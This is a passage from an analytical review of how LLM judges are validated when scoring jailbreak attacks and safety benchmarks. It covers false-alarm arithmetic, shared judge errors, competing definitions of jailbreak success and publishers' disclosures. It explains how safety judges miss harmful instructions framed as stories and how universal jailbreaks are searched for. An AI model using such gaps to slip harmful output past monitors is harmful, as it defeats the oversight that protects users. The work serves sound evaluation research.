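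These false alarms are more striking because the raters defined "harmful" broadly. They counted any compliance as harmful, even if it was partial and heavily disclaimed, without judging whether the instructions would work. If they had required usable content, they would have labelled fewer responses harmful, and there would have been even more false alarms.

The four judges all date from 2024, and none is a leading general-purpose model like those many evaluators now use. The audit is therefore strong evidence that some widely used judges produce many false positives on attack outputs, but only weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would judge the same responses.

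### How false alarms accumulate

HarmBench's formula averages over attempts, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses adds at most one percentage point to the ASR. Many evaluations instead count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of the attempts. If the model never actually complies and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

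1 − (specificity)ᴺ.

| Specificity | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

If an attack made 100 attempts at each request and every response was harmless, a judge with 99% specificity, meaning it correctly labels 99% of harmless responses, would still report success on 63% of requests. To keep that figure below 5% after 10,000 attempts per request, the judge would need a specificity above 99.9995%. Confirming that specificity would take nearly 600,000 labelled harmless responses with no false alarms.

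False positives also distort comparisons between attacks that make different numbers of attempts. Suppose two attacks each truly succeed on 20% of requests, and the judge catches every success and has 99% specificity. An attack that makes one attempt per request would score about 21%, while one that makes 100 would score about 71%.

In practice, the errors aren't independent. Repeated attempts at one request produce similar responses, so a judge may wrongly flag many of them or none, and false alarms affect fewer requests than the table suggests. An attack that keeps the response a judge scores highest has the opposite effect, because it selects for the judge's mistakes.

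Schwinn and colleagues found that correcting for the judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks in their own data. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

Multiplying by precision can overcorrect when one request has several flagged responses, because only one of them needs to be harmful for the attack to succeed. At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful would be 71% if the five were independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Extra flags don't help if the model never fulfils the request, because every flag is then a false alarm.

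Having people read the flagged responses is more reliable and often practical. If an attack makes 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, a judge with 99% specificity will wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000 responses. One person could read those in a day or two. This review removes the false alarms but doesn't recover any successful attempts the judge missed.

### Agreement between judges

Using several judges didn't solve the problem either. Schwinn and colleagues define a Judge Concordance score for a response x as

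S(x) = 1 − H(pₓ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and pₓ is the share of judges that call the response harmful. H is the entropy, which is highest when the votes are evenly split. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one vote scores 0.19, and a tie scores 0.

The score needs no labels, but it didn't reliably track accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

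A further test supports the explanation that the judges share weaknesses. The researchers measured how often each judge was right on responses that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors were unrelated, each should have been about as accurate as usual. Instead, accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30%, and from 51% to 23% for three of the four judges. The StrongREJECT filter may exaggerate these drops, since it selected harmless responses that looked harmful to at least one judge. Still, a second or third judge of the same kind evidently adds much less information than an independent judge would.

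The researchers released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one judge classified correctly, for testing future judges. They also released ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy was 70% on those requests, compared with 57% or 53% overall (the paper gives both figures). The researchers chose the 41 requests using the same labels that produced the 70%, so accuracy on new responses would probably be somewhat lower. Using only those requests also narrows what a benchmark measures. If propaganda is harder for judges to recognise than explicit violence, dropping the difficult requests could hide a model's weakness on propaganda.

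### Six definitions of success

Judges also disagree because their designers meant different things by a successful jailbreak. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six evaluators on the same labelled responses.

| Evaluator | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | The response shows the requested behaviour |
| JailbreakBench | An LLM gives one overall verdict under a fixed rubric |
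| JailbreakRadar | The response adds something beyond the prompt, gives some requested information or shows willingness to, and stays relevant |
| StrongREJECT | The response isn't a refusal and scores high enough for being specific and convincing |
| JADES | The response answers enough of the weighted sub-questions that make up the request |
| JailMeter | The relevant parts of the response match the harmful intent and are complete enough |

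A response that agrees to help and then gives one vague step out of five could count as a successful jailbreak under JailbreakRadar, which accepts incomplete and even fictional content, but not under JailMeter. Under JADES, the result would depend on how the step is scored and weighted. If it gets half marks on a sub-question worth 40% of the total, the response scores 0.2, just below the 0.25 needed for partial success. With full marks, the response would score 0.4 and meet that threshold.

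Mu used two public datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four older models under five attacks, with refusals included. Three annotators labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial success as success. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It excludes refusals, and 73 of its responses are labelled successful. Five of the evaluators need a general-purpose LLM. Mu ran them all on the same recent Qwen model, in a version without safety training so that it wouldn't refuse to grade. HarmBench used its own classifier.

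On JailbreakQR, JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, 81.2%. The judges ranked in much the same order on JailMeter-Eva.

| Evaluator | Successes caught, of 73 | Failures flagged, of 257 | Accuracy | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 95.2% | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 93.0% | 24% |
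| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85.5% | 26% |

The human labels give an attack success rate (ASR) of 22%, so all three totals are close. JailbreakBench's total is close only because its 18 missed successes offset most of its 30 false alarms. More than a third of the responses it flagged were failed attacks. A judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 78% of this dataset.

The more structured methods did better than a single overall verdict, and since the underlying model was the same, the method probably explains the gap. JADES's lead over StrongREJECT is only 11 responses on JailbreakQR and 7 on JailMeter-Eva, which could be chance. The same team created JADES and JailbreakQR, so the evaluator and the labels may share assumptions about what counts as success, as Mu acknowledges. JADES's first place on JailMeter-Eva, a rival team's dataset, is better evidence.

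Some of the measured errors reflect different definitions of a successful jailbreak. An evaluator that requires a complete answer will reject a partial one, and that rejection counts as an error against the JailbreakQR labels. Mu's figures show which evaluator best matches these annotators' definition, and a team with a stricter definition might prefer a different evaluator.

### High agreement on eight small datasets

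In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) reached a favourable conclusion about general-purpose judges. They tested 37 models with five kinds of prompt on eight datasets totalling 534 entries. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Repeating the judging five times gave at least 95.5% agreement between runs for every judge that reached that stage.

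Six of the eight datasets concern harmful or otherwise unwanted content. The other two, with 118 entries, test whether statements have the same meaning and whether answers are factually correct. Only 34 entries are jailbreaks, so a judge could get all of them wrong and still be right on 94% of the collection. If a judge got all 34 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on jailbreaks would still extend down to 90%. One person wrote all the labels.

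The study also found problems that readers can miss if they look only at F1 scores. Some models refused to judge harmful material, and content filters kept OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini out of the comparison. With step-by-step prompts, smaller models gave a readable verdict on only 74% to 85% of the jailbreak entries. The researchers weighted each dataset's F1 score by its number of usable verdicts, so datasets with more missing verdicts counted less in the average. In a real benchmark, evaluators have to decide how to count responses without a usable verdict, and counting them all as safe would lower the attack success rate.

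Nearly every judge did slightly worse when asked to review its first verdict. Models trained as safety filters did worse on average than a general model of similar size, mainly because they couldn't adapt to criteria such as harm to a brand's reputation.

### Why validations and audits can both be right

HarmBench's classifier appears in three of these studies, and its accuracy depends mostly on which responses the researchers labelled.

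| Labelled responses | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's validation set, retested by Gao | 90% |
| JailbreakQR, refusals included | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, pre-filtered and balanced | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B's responses to plain requests, pre-filtered and balanced | 58% |

The filter probably accounts for most of the fall from 90% to about 50%, because it removed the easy refusals and kept responses that other judges had misjudged. It can't explain the gap between the two models in the last rows, since both sets of responses went through it. That gap fits the researchers' argument that judges do worse on some models than others, but it is uncertain because each of the 20 combinations of model and attack contains about 137 balanced responses. With samples of that size, a 13-point difference is only just larger than chance alone could produce.

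Precision also falls when harm is rare, which helps reconcile StrongREJECT's results. On JailMeter-Eva, where 22% of responses were successes, 65 of its 80 flags were right, a precision of 81%. At the same error rates, if only 2% of attack outputs were harmful, its precision would be about 24%, close to the 22% in Schwinn and colleagues' sample. An attack that makes thousands of attempts could easily produce such a low proportion of harmful outputs. The two studies used different versions of StrongREJECT, so this calculation shows that the results are compatible, not that rarity caused the difference. Style may contribute too, since Eiras and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier missed more harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories.

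A good validation result therefore applies to responses like those in the validation set. For example, the 89.0% agreement on 600 jailbreak attempts in the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) doesn't establish a judge's precision on a new attack that makes far more attempts. Evaluators comparing attacks need human labels for each attack. A random sample of 100 flagged responses per attack would estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of unflagged responses would show whether the judge was missing successful jailbreaks.

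## Checks on judges that use no labels

Many evaluators lack the time to label 100 responses for every attack, so several research teams have tried to test judges using little more than the judges' own verdicts.

### The case for doing without labels

Researchers usually check judges without labels because human labels are expensive. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had each judge make 19,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They estimate that people would need 100 days and about $82,000 to do the same work, while an inexpensive model does it in an hour for less than $7. But validating a judge takes far fewer human comparisons, and 200 would cost about $840 at the same rate.

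People also disagree, as DICES showed for safety, and so do experts. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German law exam cases, cites research in which many markers regraded the same law exam answers. The harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

People may not be able to grade the hardest outputs reliably. Feng and colleagues' 20 graduate-level annotators took 7.3 minutes per comparison when models of varying ability had written the answers, and 10.4 minutes when one capable model had written them all. The preferred answer changed with the order of presentation in 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Different annotators saw the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement as well as any effect of order. The results suggest that human labels on close comparisons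 are noisy, but they don't suggest that a model would choose better.

### Consistency as a test

Feng and colleagues' test, SAGE, gives a judge six answers to each of 650 questions. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Two measures summarise the 30 verdicts on each question:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places.
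- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before all 30 fitted a single ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits.

A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, whichever answer is better. If a correct ranking exists, TOV is therefore a lower limit on the number of wrong verdicts, and dividing it by the total of 30 verdicts gives the judge's lowest possible error rate.

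| Judge | IPI, easy set | IPI, hard set | Lowest possible error rate, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 20% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 30% |

The paper's abstract gives "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but that figure matches only Gemini's error rate. One model wrote all six answers in the hard set, so the differences between them were small. These error rates therefore don't apply to pairs with a clear winner.

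The researchers still needed labels to test whether consistency tracks accuracy. Across 13 judges, IPI had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's deliberately misleading answers and 0.89 with the error rate on 599 labelled questions from another benchmark, RewardBench 2, so less consistent judges tended to be less accurate. With only 13 judges, however, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.94. The judges also ranged from small models to leading ones, and weak models are likely to do badly on both tests, so the correlation is much weaker evidence for choosing between two similar judges.

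A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When judges wrote a rubric for each question and used it for all 15 pairs, IPI fell by 16.1%. Applying a mistaken rubric just as strictly could also lower IPI.

### Judges that share their mistakes

Suppose three judges all treat any story as harmless. They grade ten responses, four of which are harmful.

| Responses | Label | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
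|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with direct instructions | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 3 with instructions inside a story | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| 6 with no harmful content | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The judges agree on every response and give the same verdicts when the evaluators run them again, so they pass any test of agreement or repetition. But they label 10% of the responses harmful when 40% are, and each judge is right only 70% of the time.

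Three other judges might also be right 70% of the time but make unrelated mistakes. They would all agree on only 37% of responses (0.7³ + 0.3³), but their majority vote would be right 78% of the time, so they would produce better verdicts than the judges that agree more often.

Real judges fall between these cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with different designs make different mistakes. It compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas an LLM judge reasons before it answers. The material was mostly essays, dialogue and chatbot replies, with human labels for 5,003 pairs of a response and a grading criterion.

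For each decision model, they took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer. They did so in 96.0% of 252 verdicts on Jev's errors and 86.5% of 252 on the Decider's. If the errors had been unrelated, the expected rates would have been 50.3% and 47.9%. (The researchers based these on how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and label.)

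Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors in datasets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' criteria left out. Shared training may also be a cause, since the Decider's training code uses labels from one of OpenAI's models. None of the items were jailbreaks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found shared errors in its audit, and its label-free agreement score did not reliably indicate accuracy.

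Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge in the same price tier as those in the main test. Even with the best possible cut-off for uncertainty, this method was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

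Judges that are each consistent can also contradict one another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges yes/no questions about GPT-4o mini's responses, including whether each was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters. On English responses to requests about violence, self-harm and crime, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance.

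When GPT-4o mini judged its own regulated-advice responses, it gave them all the same safety verdict, apparently "safe", in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the English responses unsafe, on the grounds that an LLM shouldn't give such advice at all. Under any one definition of safety, at least one of these judges was wrong about most of the responses. Checking GPT-4o mini's consistency across languages would not have revealed that it might be the one that was wrong. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

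### A category that disappears

Evaluators often use small open models as judges because they are free to run and can give identical verdicts every time. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) tested whether such judges can detect successful jailbreaks. She combined 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack and collected 900 responses from each of two models. Eight judges sorted the responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table shows their counts for Gemma 3 12B's responses, leaving out the few they called gibberish.

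| Judge | Refused | Evaded | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 |

Llama 3.1 8B found no successful jailbreaks, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the responses. Most responses were refusals, so a judge that always answered "refused" would have reached 72%. Repeating the judgments didn't reveal the fault either. When Bin Safi added randomness and took the majority of three verdicts, the three smallest judges' compliance counts changed by at most three responses.

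On the other model's responses, the compliance rate was 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b, so the rates differed by a factor of almost 25. The difference with the reference judge was a factor of about 17. None of these judges is ground truth, but a small human check supports the higher figures. Weighted to represent all 900 responses, the human labels gave compliance rates of 27% and 28% for the two models.

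The rubric may explain the missing cases. It describes evasion as retreating into fiction, roleplay or educational overviews without harmful detail. Several attacks ask for harmful detail in those same forms, and the small judges apparently reacted to the form. Bin Safi didn't test fine-tuned safety classifiers, or yes/no rubrics without an evasion category.

Her check uses only the label counts.

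1. Leave out any judge that agrees with the reference judge no more often than it would by always giving the reference's most common label (72% here).
2. Consider a label only if another judge gives it to at least 10% of the responses.
3. Find the judge with the second-highest count for that label, so that one judge that overuses the label can't set the standard.
4. Flag any judge whose count is a third of that or less.

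For compliance, the second-highest count in the table is 164, a third of which is about 55. The check flags Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and, narrowly, Qwen 3 8B.

The check needs no extra grading if several judges have already graded the responses, but it flags none of them if they all miss compliant responses equally often. It also fails when successful jailbreaks are rare. On a third model's responses, no judge reached the 10% minimum, so the check gave no result. The same three small judges had recognised only 2, 5 and 10 of the 41 responses that the reference judge graded as compliant.

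### Screening before experts grade

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks into a procedure for narrowing down candidate judges before experts grade anything. It tests the procedure on five judges scoring 1,200 responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students.

The procedure starts with the raw scores. Qwen3.8-27B gave scores that weren't on the scale 8% of the time. The researchers also checked 35 responses that had hit the length limit, nearly all of which trailed off into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Even without dental expertise, a reader can see that Granite-4.2-30B missed something when it rated their relevance at 0.98 out of 1 on average, almost the same as the 0.99 it gave complete responses.

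The next step compares three judges that run on local hardware with two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A local judge passes on a quality, such as correctness or safety, if its rank correlation with the commercial judges is not detectably different from the two commercial judges' correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B passed on six of the seven qualities, and Granite passed on one.

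A pass is weak evidence because the standard is low: the two commercial judges' safety ratings had a correlation of only 0.34. The rule also passes any judge whose confidence interval includes zero difference, so testing fewer responses makes it easier to pass by widening the interval.

In a study by DeShong and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39% of one coaching model's responses, while the other four judges flagged them in between 4.5% and 20%. Only expert labels could show whether GPT-6.1 Sol was too strict or the others missed real errors, and the study's final stage, in which experts grade the responses, has not yet been done.

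### Reliability figures that describe the responses

Some researchers have borrowed reliability statistics from educational testing. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines three that need no labels. KR-20 measures how far the items on a test rise and fall together. For K yes/no items,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

where pⱼ is the share of responses that satisfy item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores.

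Zhu constructed short science answers by including or leaving out statements from a ten-item checklist, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. On the 180 answers for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts, it misjudged 4.72% of the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so this figure does not measure the judge's reliability.

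KR-20 depends partly on how much the answers vary. The answers satisfied 5.51 of the ten items on average, with a standard deviation of 2.16 (a variance of 4.67). If each item is present about equally often, the item variances sum to 2.47, and KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52. This calculation uses no information about the judge. If the answers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.6, perfect grading would have produced a KR-20 of only 0.04. In Zhu's simulations, judges with the same 4.72% error rate had average KR-20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied.

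The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, are easy to mistake for the probability that a pass/fail decision is right. With a pass mark of five items, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but the dependability index was 0.60 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. On the correct verdicts, they were even lower, at 0.54 and 0.78. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a longer list, so it counts the choice of items as a source of error.

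Zhu recommends publishing each statistic beside its value on correct verdicts, which requires labels. Labels also showed that the judge was more prone to false acceptances than false rejections, accepting 10.4% of absent items and rejecting only 0.1% of present ones. Without labels, evaluators can still test how sensitive the judge is to the wording of its instructions, as Weng and colleagues did.

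### Answers of known quality

Zhu's constructed answers are controls, because the evaluators know what the verdict should be before the judge sees the answer. With controls, evaluators don't have to label real responses, but someone still has to check that the intended verdicts are right.

In GPBAM, models write full legal opinions on 81 cases, and three LLM judges score each opinion by comparing it with a reference solution. The result is the median of their scores. Zubaer and colleagues also had the judges score the reference solutions, solutions to the wrong case, and texts that only repeated the facts of the case. The reference solutions scored 100, while the wrong-case solutions and the repeated facts scored 0.

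The wrong-case solutions are the most informative control. They are long, competent and written in the conventions of a legal opinion, so judges that rewarded style would have given them points. A reference solution should easily score 100, because the judges are given the same text.

These controls lie at the ends of the scale, while the 32 models in the benchmark scored between 4.81 and 76.42. A set of judges could pass all three tests and still give 60 to an opinion that deserves 40. Intermediate controls, such as a reference solution with some of its arguments removed, would test for this error. For a safety judge, evaluators could use a refusal followed by full instructions, as Mazeika and colleagues did when choosing HarmBench's judge. There is little point in labelling more responses for a judge that fails such an easy case, though passing it does not rule out failure on real attacks.

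### Where the labels should go

Evaluators can find judges' errors with fewer labels by checking the responses on which the judges disagree. Suppose two judges grade 1,000 responses as harmful or safe and disagree on 100. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 100. If people label them and find that Judge A was right on 70 and Judge B on 30, Judge A is 4 percentage points more accurate over the whole set. The other 900 responses don't affect that difference, because the judges were either both right or both wrong on each one.

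Judge A's accuracy also depends on the 900 responses on which the judges agreed. Because these are unlabeled, its accuracy could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The evaluators therefore also need to label a random sample of them. If 8 of 100 sampled verdicts are wrong, about 72 of the 900 are, with a 95% interval of 37 to 135. Judge A then has about 102 errors in total and an accuracy of about 90%. The second judge also made roughly 70% of these errors, and comparing the two judges could not have revealed those shared errors.

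## What benchmark publishers and developers report about their judges

Independent audits cover only a few judges, so readers of a benchmark usually depend on what its publisher discloses. A useful disclosure includes the number of labels, who made them, which responses they cover, how often the judge erred in each direction, and whether the publisher corrected the headline score for those errors.

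### How often researchers check their judges

Most papers that use an LLM judge don't report comparing its ratings with human ratings. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on open-ended text generation, such as dialogue and summarisation, from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share that used a judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share that used human evaluation (43%). In 2025, 16% of papers compared a judge with human ratings, or about one in three of those that used a judge.

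LLMs also produced these counts. When the researchers checked them against human labels for 110 papers, the LLMs had found every paper that used a judge, but 16% of the papers they identified didn't use one. The same error rate would reduce the 46% to about 39%, although the researchers later removed many off-topic papers, which probably reduced the error. The survey covers text generation in general, so it is only a rough guide to safety benchmarks.

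Researchers often leave out sampling error too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research integrity when a prompt pressures them not to. To validate its judges, three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. GPT-5.5 matched their majority verdict on 90.8% of the responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest on covert requests.

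The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the benchmark's responses, more often than either agreed with people. On the labelled responses, they differed from the human majority 9.2% and 8.5% of the time. If they agreed with each other equally often on those responses, both differed from the human majority on the same responses at least (9.2 + 8.5 − 3.7) / 2 = 7% of the time, so at least three-quarters of each judge's errors would be shared.

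An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, annotators graded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They rejected 22 of the 225 answers that the judge had accepted, and accepted 9 of the 225 that it had rejected. If those shares hold for a given model, the judge overstates the model's accuracy when the score is above about 29% and understates it below that. A score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 56%. The annotators used the same reference answers as the judge, so this check can't detect errors in the references.

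Some scores combine several verdicts on each response. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) argues that the rule for combining verdicts could be wrong even if most of the verdicts are right. The researchers therefore had six raters check the final labels used to calculate the headline rates. Two of the six were models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make the same errors as the judge. The paper also reports agreement with the four human raters alone.

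### Citing agreement and measuring it

Researchers can also justify a judge by citing other studies that found agreement between LLM judges and people. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how early reports that LLM ratings correlated with human ratings led researchers to use LLM judges for many tasks. But a judge that ranks chatbot answers much as people do may still be poor at recognising harm.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to make models safe without constant refusals, and uses GPT-4o to judge how often the responses are safe. To support this choice, the paper cites studies that found rank correlations with human preferences above 0.94 and a kappa of about 0.80. It also compares GPT-4o with three other models on responses from its own experiments, and reports average agreement of 84% to 92%. Neither kind of evidence shows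 whether GPT-4o was too strict or too lenient on these responses.

Three of the researchers then labelled 152 responses, half of which GPT-4o had classified as safe and half as unsafe. The table gives their counts and the kappa those counts imply.

| Annotator | "Safe" verdicts relabelled unsafe | "Unsafe" verdicts relabelled safe | Kappa with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 76 | 0.89 |
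| 2 | 0 of 76 | 5 of 76 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 of 76 | 15 of 76 | 0.76 |

The cited kappa of 0.80 was a reasonable guess, but only the new labels showed that GPT-4o was stricter than all three annotators. This affects the headline comparison, in which GPT-4o rated 17% of the original model's responses safe and 91% of the best new version's. If the annotators' average corrections apply equally to both models, the original model's rate would rise to about 27% and the new version's would stay near 90%. The improvement would shrink from 73 points to 63, which is still very large.

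Seventy-six responses per verdict are too few to establish that the corrections are the same for both models. The annotators also had a stake in the result. The third annotator judged three times as many "unsafe" verdicts too strict as the second did.

### A judge that misses jailbreaks

The research organisation FAR.AI is unusually open about the errors of the judge used in its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The leaderboard tests models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counts as "universal" for a model in one domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

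GPT-5.4-mini scores each response for compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of expected harmful details it contains. A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if it passes all three thresholds. This makes false alarms rare, but the judge misses a real jailbreak if any one score is too low.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack models to find weaknesses) labelled 600 responses. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and agreement between labellers was 0.80 (kappa). The judge agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of the responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

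The agreement rate is slightly inflated. Reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first label differed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the judge on 18. This raised agreement from 86.0% to 89.0%. The review could only increase agreement because reviewers didn't recheck the other 516 responses, where the judge and the label could both have been wrong.

Because the judge misses some successful jailbreaks, the 75% threshold is much stricter than it looks. At these error rates, a jailbreak with a true success rate of θ has an expected measured rate of 0.764θ + 0.023(1 − θ), which reaches 75% only when θ is about 98%. The table also gives the approximate chance of passing the final 72-request test, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

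| True success rate | Expected measured rate | Chance of counting as universal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | about 66% |
| 90% | 69% | about 15% |
| 75% | 58% | under 1% |

FAR.AI doesn't correct the published counts for these errors, although it acknowledges that the testing may have found more jailbreaks than the counts show. The counts are therefore probably too low, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak too high. FAR.AI validated the final verdict on each response, but the headline count also depends on the 75% threshold, which magnifies the judge's errors.

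This effect is larger in biology than in the cyber domain. The judge missed 20 of the 60 real jailbreaks in biology, so a biology jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score 67%. It missed 5 of 44 in the cyber domain, where a jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score 89%. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the judge's misses may be part of the reason. But the judge can't have missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, because ten expert-designed biology jailbreaks passed the threshold on the older Grok 4.3.

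The 23.6% miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI chose the responses to label. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, it selected roughly equal numbers that the judge had flagged and passed. People confirmed 188 of the 194 flagged responses as jailbreaks, but also found 58 jailbreaks among the 206 that the judge had passed. The published rate is right for these two models only if the judge flags about half of all attempts. If it flags only 10%, and the same shares of flagged and passed responses are jailbreaks, it misses about 72% of the jailbreaks.

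FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates were similar across them. But it could estimate miss rates only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The labelled set also included 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contain no jailbreaks for either, so the judge's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown. Reviewers had first labelled five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, but a second review overturned all five labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the four headline models in the labelled set.

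The human labels are better evidence for the ranking than the judge's error rates. People read 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks, so the true success rate across those attempts was probably below 2%. This is only indirect evidence about the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't depend on the judge.

### A judge that flags safe responses

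*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. A group of LLMs judges each response. It checks for a refusal, decodes disguised text, and rates whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or helps the user carry it out. The measured unsafe rate rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

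| | AI Security Leaderboard | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | 600 | 859 |
| Responses labelled by more than one person | 120 | 40 |
| Unsafe responses judged safe | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses flagged as unsafe | 2.3% | 37.9% |
| Headline result | count of universal jailbreaks, uncorrected | unsafe rates, uncorrected, and grades relative to a reference model |

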